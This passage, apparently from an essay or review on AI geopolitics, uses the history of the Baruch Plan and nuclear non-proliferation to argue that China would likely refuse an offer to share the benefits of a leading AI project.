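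Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's idea of sharing the benefits with countries that give up their own projects. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other. China would have similar grounds to refuse an offer from a project designed to keep it behind.
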